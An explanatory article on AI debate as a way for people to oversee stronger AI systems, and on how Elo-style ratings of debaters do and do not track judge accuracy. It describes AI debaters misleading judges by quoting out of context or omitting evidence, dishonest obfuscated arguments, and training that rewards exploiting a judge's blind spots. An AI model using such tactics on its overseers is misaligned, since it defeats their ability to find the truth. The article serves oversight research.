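# Head-to-head ratings of AI persuaders, and whether persuasive skill leads judges to the truth

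## What is being measured, and why might winning arguments have anything to do with truth?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI system, decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do. Researchers have since run large numbers of debates and turned the wins and losses into ratings like those used in chess. A high rating means that a system often persuades judges, but the answer it persuades them of may be wrong. Whether judges also reach the right answer has so far varied with the task, the judge and whether the persuader faces an opponent.

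### A debate about a hike

In one such debate, two AI systems had read a science-fiction story about a boy named Eddie who hunts for uranium. The question was who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. Both sides agreed that she is Eddie's friend and neighbor and goes on a hike with him. Debater A argued that the two looked for uranium, found none and ate lunch. Debater B argued that Eddie spent the hike teaching her about isotopes, and backed this with a genuine passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive. Debater A replied that the passage comes from a conversation over dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie for the explanation. The human judge, who had not read the story, correctly chose A with 85% confidence.

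*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes this transcript and several that turned out less well. Each debater had three turns of at most 150 words. Software marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the judge was told to trust only those. The experimenters knew the correct answer, the *ground truth*, and kept it from the judge. *Judge accuracy* is the share of questions on which the judge picks that answer.

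A judge may know or guess the answer without any help, so accuracy is usually compared with the *unaided-judge baseline*, the accuracy of the same judge given only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues call this the "naive" judge, while Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call it "QA without article". With two answers, pure guessing gives 50%. Asking about fiction helps keep the baseline low. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges gave odds between 45% and 55% before hearing any arguments in 91% of debates.

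In the Teena contest, the debaters had the story but the judge did not. This *information gap* is a convenient but imperfect substitute for the situation that worries researchers, in which AI systems are cleverer than the person supervising them. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Kenton and colleagues object that future systems will probably also outdo people at mathematics, logic and much else, so they added tasks in which judge and debaters see the same material. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate's advantage weakens once the judge can see the passage, so part of the gain may come from debaters supplying evidence.

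Researchers also compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for one answer and nobody argues back. Another transcript from Khan and colleagues shows how a consultant can mislead a judge. The question was why nobody in a small town has heard of a man named Haron Gorka, and the correct answer is that he is a visitor from another star system. The consultant was assigned to argue that he was using a false name, so it quoted puzzled locals and left out the lines about star travel. The judge asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor but still settled on the wrong answer, with 55% confidence. In these experiments the consultant defends the correct answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model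 toward answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method rewards a model for sounding truthful.

In *self-play*, two copies of the same system debate each other, so the sides have equal skill and any advantage must come from the answers or the order of speaking. In *cross-play*, different systems debate each other so that experimenters can find out which wins more.

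### The 2018 proposal

In the original game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge names the winner. The game is zero-sum. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Most later experiments, and the one in the 2018 paper, assign one side the wrong answer because that is the easiest way to test how well lying works.

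Irving and colleagues base the proposal on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, lies should lose when a system trains by playing against itself, and the training should move the system toward true answers and good arguments for them.

Counting prime numbers shows how a refutation can take little work even when the question is enormous. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, and the judge cannot check her total. Bob asks her for the count in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of those two counts is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about thirty rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Alice is therefore safe from refutation only if she gives the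 true total at the start.

The general version comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they need. Suppose a judge can do only calculations whose number of steps grows no faster than some power of the question's length. By watching perfectly played debates, that judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Without debaters, the same judge could check only answers that come with a short proof. "AI Safety via Debate" calls this an analogy and says real systems are not expected to reach anything like all of PSPACE.

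Their experiment was much smaller. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. An honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels, which they could select but not fake. A search program chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations, so both sides played close to their best. Given six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. With debate, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work. The honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. This is fair evidence that the claim can hold, but only in a setting where every statement is a checkable fact. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, published later in 2018, asked whether the assumption would hold outside such settings.

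### A claim about games played well

Irving and colleagues hope that debaters will be honest at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Real debaters fall short of this, and Irving and colleagues concede that their hope for play that is merely close to optimal "is far from a solid argument". They also require debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger one may tell lies that its opponent cannot expose. Their argument therefore does not fully cover matches between unequal systems, which are what a rating tournament consists of.

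In a third transcript from Khan and colleagues, the correct debater argued poorly and lost. The story is about two visitors from other planets, Paul and the narrator, who meet in Tangier and explain their business on Earth. Paul is researching a source of meat, and the narrator is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The wrong debater attributed the narrator's speech to Paul. The correct debater denied this twice but relied in all three turns on the same quotation, which didn't show who was speaking. In the story, Paul's speech ends with "How about you?" and the tourist speech comes next, so a slightly longer excerpt would probably have settled the matter. The judge complained that nothing showed who said what and chose the wrong answer, at 55% confidence. Human debaters often fail in similar ways. In a study by Michael and colleagues, many of the debaters came from a university debating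 team, yet the honest side had neglected important evidence in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

Better debaters might avoid the losses in these cases if the best play favors the truth, but theorists have found conditions under which it does not.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose judging a debate format by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. In their simplest model, the world is a list of facts, each debater reveals one true fact per turn, and the judge reasons perfectly from those facts. If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has turns, an honest debater can reveal them all and win. Shorter debates can fail completely, even when nobody lies or makes a mistake. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of six switches are on, each switch is on or off at random, and each side has five turns.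 An honest debater can reveal only five switches. If the opponent spends every turn on irrelevant facts, the judge never learns the state of the sixth switch and still considers odd and even equally likely.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports a more worrying problem from debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. The paper illustrates this with RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians can show to be composite without knowing its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and so has none. The honest debater knows that one of the two statements is false but would have to factor the number to say which. Honest arguments can be long and fragile too, so the judge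 cannot simply reject every long argument. Obfuscated arguments therefore contradict the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Part of the answer is to outlaw fragile arguments, which a single error can overturn. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025) does this, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies and strengthens the approach. The later paper gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose Alice lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so at least a quarter of those on her list don't. Bob has at least a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one listed paper at random, and ten picks raise that to about 94%. If Alice had instead listed 50 papers out of 99, a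 single wrong one could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile.

Under this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy on each question, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. The 2025 version guaranteed honesty only on average across questions, and Bob's winning reply could depend in complicated ways on Alice's particular lie. The newer proof still covers only problems that can be broken into parts without becoming fragile, and it takes the judge's answer to the last, simplest question as given. It also does not establish whether training finds the honest strategy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), convincing a judge of the truth appeared considerably harder to learn than exploiting the judge's blind spots.

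### A score that needs no answer key

Khan and colleagues measure a debater's persuasiveness by how often the judge picks its answer. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, they have the two debaters swap answers and argue again, then average the two results. They compute Elo ratings from many such win rates, and the difference between two debaters' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

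This procedure is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know which answer was right. When AI systems work on questions that no person can check, researchers can't calculate judge accuracy, but they can still collect win rates as easily as before. Developers can also improve win rates directly. Khan and colleagues had a model write up to sixteen versions of an argument and had a second model, which had not seen the story, choose the one most likely to persuade. The same method would work on an open scientific question.

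We can infer very little about a judge's accuracy from a debater's win rate alone. Suppose a debater defends the correct answer in half of its contests. It wins a share *c* of those and a share *i* of the contests in which it defends the wrong answer, so its win rate is (*c* + *i*)/2. The judge is right whenever the debater wins with the correct answer or loses with the wrong one, so judge accuracy is (*c* + 1 − *i*)/2. If the debater always wins with the correct answer and wins 40% of the time with the wrong one, its win rate is 70% and the judge is right in 80% of contests. If it instead wins 40% of the time with the correct answer and always wins with the wrong one, its win rate is still 70%, but the judge is right in 20% of contests.

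So the evidence linking persuasive skill to accuracy has to come from experiments on questions with known answers, and we have to hope the link holds for other questions. Khan and colleagues found that judges' accuracy rose with the skill of debaters and fell with the skill of lone consultants. If accuracy did not rise with debaters' skill, optimizing for win rate would amount to training systems to mislead. The 2018 paper has a section on this worry, titled "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!"

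### Three things called persuasiveness

For debate ratings, persuasion means winning a judge's verdict. Researchers also use the word for being rated the better arguer, as when listeners score two speakers on how convincing or informative they were, and for changing what someone believes, which requires asking people their opinion before and after. These can differ. A listener may admire a speech and keep their opinion, or drop it because a clumsy speaker mentioned one inconvenient fact. A debate judge who begins at even odds may reach a verdict without having had an opinion to change.

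Different measures of who won a debate gave different results in February 2019, when IBM's Project Debater, an AI system built for live spoken debate, met the champion debater Harish Natarajan in San Francisco. Natarajan argued against subsidizing preschools. The audience voted before and after such debates, and the side that gained more votes won, as IBM's Noam Slonim explained in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*. Natarajan won because support for his side rose from 13% to 30%, according to Synced (2019). But almost 60% of the audience said that Project Debater had enriched their knowledge of the subject, against 20% for Natarajan, a split that Fortune (2019) also reported. Enriching knowledge is not quite the same as arguing well, but Project Debater would have ranked first on that question. Natarajan also would not have won a simple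 majority vote on the topic, since 70% of the audience still did not take his side.

The gap can widen when the judge is an AI system. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used online discussions in which people post an opinion and report whether a reply changed it. It compared those reports with language models' judgments of the same exchanges. Agreement was between 0.079 and 0.178, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single forum replies differ greatly from a structured debate with a right answer, but agreement that low is a reason not to treat a rating from AI judges as a measure of how well a system can persuade people.

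## How are wins and losses turned into a rating?

Debate researchers mostly use the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The International Chess Federation adopted it in 1970, as Robbins notes in *Assessing the Convergence of the Elo Ranking Model*, and Go, Scrabble and tennis now have versions of it too. If debaters A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

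Two debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated debater's chance to 64%, a lead of 200 to 76% and a lead of 400 to 91%. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

The formula can also be reversed, so a win rate of *p* corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, a version of Claude 2.1 that revised its arguments after criticism beat plain GPT-3.5-Turbo 86.5% of the time, which implies a lead of about 323 points. A version of GPT-4-Turbo that chose the best of 16 drafts won 50.5% of its debates against a version that chose the best of 32, which implies a lead of only 3 or 4 points.

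Statisticians call the same formula the Bradley–Terry model. They give each player a positive strength *w*, and A beats B with probability w_A/(w_A + w_B), so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Setting *w* equal to 10^(E/400) turns this into Elo's formula. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) make the same substitution in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, with *e* in place of 10. The 400 only sets the size of a point. Kenton and colleagues used 500, so a 100-point lead in their ratings means a 61% chance of winning, compared with 64% when the number is 400.

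### Updating after each game, or fitting all games at once

Chess federations update ratings as the games come in:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. Suppose A leads B by 100 points and K is 20. The formula gives A a 64% chance of winning, so A gains only 7.2 points for a win but drops 12.8 for a loss. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

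A large K lets a rating catch up with a player who is improving, but it also makes the rating jump after every lucky win. The chess federation starts new players at a K of 40, then lowers it to 20 after 30 games and to 10 once a player reaches a rating of 2400. Robbins simulated a large population of players whose true skill never changed. After 250 games each, a K of 10 put them in nearly the right order, with a correlation above 0.98 between rating and skill. But with a K of 20 or more, the predicted chances of winning were still wrong by more than 10% on average. Real competitors may also play too few games for their ratings to settle. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) examined six years of the world ranking in men's football and found that the ratings of most national teams had not settled.

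Game-by-game ratings also depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B start level with a K of 40, and each wins once. If A wins first, it gains 20 points and becomes the favorite, so it then loses 22.3 points when B wins and finishes 2.3 below where it started. If A loses first, it finishes 2.3 above. This is reasonable for people, because the latest game is better evidence of their current form, but the order should make no difference for an AI model that doesn't change between games.

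In 2023 the group LMSYS ran a website where visitors compared answers from two AI models and voted for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that LMSYS first updated ratings after each vote, found that they varied considerably, and switched to fitting all the votes at once. It could do this because it had the complete record of votes and most of the models never changed. Companies can, without notice, alter models that run on their own servers, so LMSYS also began to rate dated versions separately. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 were rated 1201 and 1152, though they had faced different opponents and perhaps different kinds of voters.

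Fitting everything at once means searching for the set of ratings that best reproduces the whole record. The usual method is maximum likelihood. For any proposed set of ratings, the formula gives a probability for each result that occurred, and the product of these is the probability of the entire record. It is easier to work with the logarithm of that product:

log-likelihood = sum over all games of [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

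Here *p* is the predicted chance that the first debater wins, and *y* is 1 if it won and 0 if it did not. A computer adjusts the ratings until the sum is as large as possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this method whenever the full history is available. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) points out that it also doesn't require choosing K.

Szczecinski shows that each Elo update is a single step uphill on this log-likelihood, using one game, with K controlling the length of the step. This is exact only for the formula given above, and approximate for the bell curve that Elo used to predict results in his 1978 book. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove that if K stays fixed, the ratings generally remain somewhat biased however many games the players play, although a small K keeps the bias small.

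Khan and colleagues also fitted all their results together, but they minimized the squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. Kenton and colleagues used the likelihood instead because they found it worked better with few games. The choice probably mattered little in the larger tournament, where the ratings correlated at 0.99 with those from TrueSkill, a rating system that works differently.

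Three matches from Khan and colleagues show why a fit is necessary. Claude 2.1 choosing the best of four drafts won 58.7% of its debates against a version that revised its drafts, which implies a lead of 61 points. The revising version won 54.4% against plain Claude 2.1, which implies a lead of 31. Together these results put the best-of-four version 92 points ahead of the plain one, but it won 59.9% of their debates, which implies a lead of only 70. No three ratings can match all of these results exactly. A least-squares fit to these matches alone gives ratings of about 77, 23 and 0, and each predicted win rate is wrong by about one percentage point. Chance could easily produce an error of that size on the 291 questions in each match. Much larger errors would suggest that a single rating per debater is not enough to describe them.

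### The zero point and the margin of error

Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes none of the predictions, so researchers have to choose a zero point. Khan and colleagues gave plain Claude 2.1 a rating of zero, while Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti make all the ratings add up to zero. In Khan and colleagues' study, GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of sixteen drafts had a rating of 141 across all the AI judges, which means only that it should beat plain Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time. A rating of 141 from another tournament could mean something quite different. If two groups of debaters never meet, even indirectly through other opponents, no calculation can place them on one scale.

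Researchers use the bootstrap to estimate how much luck went into a rating. They draw games at random from the record, allowing the same game to be drawn more than once, until they have a new record of the same size. Then they fit the ratings again. They repeat this many times and report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting ratings as a 95% confidence interval. Khan and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions, and Kenton and colleagues used 500.

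LMSYS first calculated its intervals by shuffling the order of the votes and rerunning the game-by-game updates, which made the intervals too wide. Once it fitted all the votes together, the widths reflected how much evidence there was, so new models with few votes had wider intervals.

A bootstrap interval reflects only the uncertainty from which games were recorded. A new judge or subject could move the ratings much further. If plain Claude 2.1 is fixed at a rating of zero, its own interval has no width, and every other interval describes a lead over Claude 2.1. To compare two other debaters, researchers should calculate the difference between their ratings in each bootstrap repetition, since both ratings may rise or fall together.

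### Making the matches fair

If two equally skilled debaters argue over a question where one answer wins 80% of the time, whoever defends it, the debater with that answer will appear 241 points stronger. Swapping answers, as Khan and colleagues did in every match, brings both debaters' average win rates back to 50%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, rated four models on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. When the models wrote their arguments simultaneously, each argued for both positions. When they spoke in turn, the models chose their own positions, and two models that preferred opposite positions never swapped. A model that preferred the easier position therefore kept that advantage.

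The order in which the two sides appear may also affect the verdict. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when only the order changed, and could be more than 98% confident both times. They showed the judge each transcript in both orders and averaged the verdicts. This was possible because their debaters wrote each round simultaneously and never referred to themselves as A or B. When debaters take turns, the second speaker replies to the first, so the transcript would make no sense in the opposite order. Carro and colleagues used this format, so they could only alternate which model opened. The second speaker won significantly more than half the time in all but one pairing.

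Kenton and colleagues think choosing the order at random is enough. When they ran each question in both orders, they needed twice as many runs, but average judge accuracy did not change significantly. Random order still leaves some noise in each rating, but over many games it does not favor any debater.

Length can also affect ratings. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, the debaters who wrote more earned higher ratings from GPT-4-Turbo. In the main tournament, the researchers set a target of 100 words and tried to reject any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

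Twenty debaters can form 190 pairs, and each match in this tournament involved hundreds of debates, so Khan and colleagues used Swiss pairing, a system from chess tournaments. They first ranked the debaters by likely strength, based on smaller trials. Neighbors in the ranking played each other, and the winner of each match received a point. They then sorted the list again by points and matched each debater with the nearest one it had not yet met. Four rounds produced 40 matches, and they skipped a fifth round to save money. They used the points only to choose opponents, and calculated the ratings from the win rates in all 40 matches.

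Close matches also provide more information about the difference between two ratings. The information from one match is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the favorite's chance of winning, so a match between equals provides about five times as much information as one the favorite has a 95% chance of winning. The drawback of pairing debaters with similar ratings is that those from opposite ends of the list seldom meet. The estimated distance between the best and the worst then depends mostly on chains of matches through debaters in the middle, and on the assumption that rating differences add up along each chain.

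Smaller studies need such a system less. Carro and colleagues had only four models and ran all six pairings. Kenton and colleagues sampled 512 pairings among five debaters and had the debaters exchange only opening arguments.

### Separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers

Averaging over both sides makes a comparison fair, but it hides whether a debater won by defending the truth or by defending a falsehood. If the experimenters know the correct answers, they can treat each debater as two players, one that always defends the correct answer and one that always defends the incorrect answer. This is how the five debaters of Kenton and colleagues became ten players. The first player has the debater's *correct rating*, C, and the second has its *incorrect rating*, I. When A defends the correct answer against B, the formula becomes

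P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((I_B − C_A)/400))

Each game is between a correct-side player and an incorrect-side player, so the fit also determines how far apart the two kinds of rating are. A debater's *correct-side advantage* is C − I, which doesn't depend on the choice of zero point. The *aggregate rating* comes from win rates averaged over both sides.

Researchers can split ratings by other conditions too. For contested questions, Carro and colleagues gave each model one rating for defending the position it had favored beforehand and another for opposing it. All four models rated higher when defending the position they had favored.

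The correct-side advantage leads directly to a prediction about judge accuracy. In self-play, both copies of a debater have the same correct and incorrect ratings. One copy defends the correct answer with rating C against another that defends the incorrect answer with rating I, and the judge is right exactly when the first copy wins. Therefore

predicted judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−advantage/400))

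An advantage of zero predicts 50% accuracy, and advantages of 40, 100 and 200 points predict about 56%, 64% and 76%. Reaching 90% would take an advantage of about 382 points. With a negative advantage, the judge would be wrong more often than right.

Since the ratings come from cross-play, researchers can test this prediction with self-play debates. Khan and colleagues used 400 new questions for self-play, so overlap between the two question sets could not explain any relation between ratings and accuracy.

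Self-play also keeps differences in skill from distorting the accuracy figure. Suppose two debaters each have an advantage of 100 points, but one is 400 points stronger than the other on both sides. The judge is right about 95% of the time when the stronger debater has the correct answer, but only about 15% of the time when it has the incorrect one. Overall accuracy is 55%, compared with 64% for two equally strong debaters. This is one reason Irving, Christiano and Amodei require opponents to be roughly equal.

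### A better debater with a less accurate judge

Suppose debater A is rated 220 when defending the correct answer and 180 when defending the incorrect one, while debater B is rated 50 and −50. A leads B by 270 points and wins 83% of the time when it defends the correct answer, and leads by 130 points and wins 68% of the time when it defends the incorrect one. If they defend each side equally often, A wins about 75% of their debates, so its aggregate rating is about 193 points higher than B's.

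Although A has the higher rating, its correct-side advantage is only 40 points, while B's is 100. A judge is predicted to be right in 56% of debates between two copies of A and 64% of debates between two copies of B. A developer who replaced B with A because of A's higher rating would make the judge less accurate.

Two more invented debaters, C and D, show how widely accuracy can vary when the win rate is nearly the same:

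| Debater | Correct rating | Incorrect rating | Win rate against B | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50 | −50 | 50% | 64% |
| A | 220 | 180 | 75% | 56% |
| C | 300 | 100 | 73% | 76% |
| D | 180 | 220 | 76% | 44% |

Adding the same number of points to both of a debater's ratings raises its win rate against other debaters but doesn't change the judge's accuracy when the debater argues against itself.

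Each pattern could come from a different kind of skill. Fluent writing might help a debater equally with either answer, as in A. Finding the decisive passage in a story should help more when that passage supports the debater's answer, as in C. Skill at quoting out of context might help mostly with incorrect answers, as in D.

Judge accuracy can also rise because debaters become less persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend an incorrect answer, probably because their training had encouraged honesty. If a model always conceded then, the judge would always be right, but the model's aggregate rating would fall. Such a model would also be useless on questions whose answers it did not know. Khan and colleagues therefore advise developers to aim for higher ratings, rather than higher judge accuracy, when improving debaters.

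That advice helps judges only if debaters with higher aggregate ratings also tend to have larger correct-side advantages. The formula allows this relation, its opposite or no relation, so experimenters have to measure it for particular debaters, judges and questions.

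## When can a single number describe persuasive skill?

Giving each debater one rating assumes that results are transitive and additive. Results are *transitive* if A usually beats C whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C. They are *additive* if A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Additivity is the stricter assumption, since it implies transitivity and transitive results often don't satisfy it.

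Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Each result implies a lead of 147 Elo points, so A should lead C by 294 points and win 84% of their debates. If A wins only 70% of them, the results are transitive but not additive. If A wins only 30%, the three debaters form a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors. Elo's method then gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match, an error of 20 percentage points.

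### Separating the ranking from the cycle

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) showed how to split any complete table of win rates into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Ratings can describe only the transitive part. They convert each win rate into a lead, and a player's rating is its average lead over everyone in the pool, counting a lead of zero over itself. Subtracting the leads predicted from these ratings from the observed leads gives the cyclic part.

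If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time, then A leads both of the others by 147 points, so its rating is (0 + 147 + 147)/3, or 98. B's rating is 0 and C's is −98. These ratings predict that A leads B by 98 points, B leads C by 98 and A leads C by 196. Subtracting these predictions from the observed leads of 147 leaves 49 points for A over B, 49 for B over C and 49 for C over A. The results therefore contain a small cycle, even though A clearly ranks first and C last.

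| A's win rate against C | Ratings of A, B and C | Size of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 147, 0, −147 | 0 points |
| 70% | 98, 0, −98 | 49 points |
| 30% | 0, 0, 0 | 147 points |

In the middle case, maximum likelihood gives nearly the same ratings of 100, 0 and −100. They predict win rates of 64%, 64% and 76%, but the actual rate was 70% in all three.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a much larger cycle among programs that play the board game Go. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second version won every game against a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong favorite in two of these three pairings.

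Their alternative, *multidimensional Elo*, gives each player extra numbers besides a rating. In the simplest version, these are the coordinates *x* and *y* of a point on a plane, and the formula adds x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B to A's lead over B. Three players spaced evenly around the center of the plane each gain an advantage over the next, so they form a cycle. If all the players are at the center, the formula reduces to ordinary Elo. This version picked the right favorite in all three Go pairings, and its predictions were off by at most about six percentage points. But eight programs form only 28 pairs, and the method had up to 24 numbers to adjust, so it was likely to fit the table well.

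### The wrong debater can come first without a cycle

*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes transitive games in which Elo gets the order wrong. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is favored against both opponents, but its average win rate is 55%, compared with 70% for B. If every pair meets equally often, fitting Elo by maximum likelihood puts B about 77 points ahead of A and predicts that B will win 61% of its debates with A.

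Which debater should come first depends on the purpose of the ranking. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a choice between voting rules. Some rules always select a contestant that beats each of the others head to head, which here is A. The Borda count, which in effect adds up wins against all opponents, would select B. A developer who wants a debater that no rival beats more than half the time should prefer A, but a developer who expects many weak opponents may prefer B.

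Elo does get the order right under a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires the better of two players to do at least as well as the other against every third player. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove this for tournaments in which all pairs are equally likely to meet and the number of games grows without limit. The debaters who each win 70% satisfy the condition, so Elo orders them correctly even though it gets their win rates wrong. In the other example, B does better than A against C, which violates the condition. Tang and colleagues also show that Elo can get the order wrong when some pairs are more likely to meet than others, even if the condition holds.

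Bertrand and colleagues replace the single rating with two numbers, *strength* and *consistency*. The formula multiplies the difference in strength by both players' consistency, so a very consistent player nearly always beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In the example above, A would have the greatest strength but low consistency, which keeps all its matches close.

In a test on a collection of games, this system predicted a hidden 20% of the match-ups from the rest. It predicted better than Elo on average, and the gains were larger in games known for cycles, such as Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields. When the results were pure noise, the extra numbers made predictions worse.

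### Why persuasion might violate these assumptions

Additivity is likely to fail in debates because skill matters more on some questions than on others. Suppose the judge is already certain of the answer to half the questions, so whichever debater defends that answer wins. After swapping sides, each debater has won half of these debates. On the remaining questions, A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400.

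A then beats B on 91% of the questions where skill matters and 50% of the others, or about 70% overall. B beats C equally often. A beats C on 99% of the questions where skill matters, but only about 75% overall. Elo would predict 85% from the first two results. Adding more questions on which the judge is already certain would also bring the ratings closer together, even if no persuader's skill changed.

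Debaters may also be better at some subjects than others. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo uses only the results of games and no information about the task. If a debater is excellent on medical questions and poor on legal ones, its rating depends on how many of each the organizers include.

Cycles could arise if styles of argument counter one another. A debater who makes many quick claims might beat a careful opponent who runs out of words while answering them. The careful debater might beat someone who relies on one bold claim, by refuting it. The debater with the bold claim might beat the one with many quick claims, because the judge remembers the bold claim better. This is conjecture, but the Go results show that a cycle can include two versions of the same program.

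A panel of judges can produce a cycle even if each judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose three judges rank three debaters as follows:

| Judge | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. By majority vote, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. This is *Condorcet's paradox*. Elo would rate the three debaters equally and predict a 50% chance of winning for each side, even though the result of every match is certain. If a randomly chosen judge decided each debate instead, the cycle would remain, but each favorite would win only two thirds of the time.

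The paradox can arise even with a single judge. If the three rows were medicine, law and history, and that judge decided debates on all three, the overall win rates would form the same cycle. Separate ratings for each judge or subject would solve the problem in these examples, but they require more debates and don't provide a way to combine the separate rankings into one.

### Ratings depend on the pool of opponents

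If results are not additive, a debater's rating depends partly on which opponents it faces. In the earlier example, A beats both B and C 70% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. If A debates only B, and C debates only B, A is rated 294 points above C. If B and C each debate only A, they get equal ratings, although B usually beats C. If A and B each debate only C, they also get equal ratings, although A usually beats B.

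Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever results are not additive, at least two schedules lead to different ratings, however many games the players play. They also prove that any fixed schedule connecting all the players has exactly one set of ratings at which no further change is expected. Ratings that have settled may therefore still reflect the schedule as well as the players' skill. This matters for Khan and colleagues' tournament, where Swiss pairing left most pairs of debaters unmatched.

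A ranking depends even more on the choice of opponent when every entrant faces the same one. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers that 20 AI models gave to a standard set of instructions. They ranked the models by win rate against a single opponent, using each of the 20 models as the opponent in turn. On average, two of these rankings put only 61% of the models in the same position.

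Duplicate entrants can also distort ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues consider a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. All three have equal ratings until someone enters a second copy of C. The copy gives B another opponent it nearly always beats and A another it nearly always loses to. Maximum likelihood ratings then put B about 180 points ahead of A, even though A still beats B about 99% of the time.

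Copies can distort the ratings even without a cycle. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of B, the fitted ratings predict that A will beat C about 78% of the time. With ten copies, the prediction falls to about 63%. Nearly all the games now involve a copy of B, and because those games are close to even, they pull the three ratings together.

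Persuasion tournaments often include near copies, since researchers enter the same model several times with different numbers of drafts to choose from. If one model's style happens to beat another's, entering more versions of the losing model can raise the winner's rating. Copies would not distort the ratings if results were perfectly additive.

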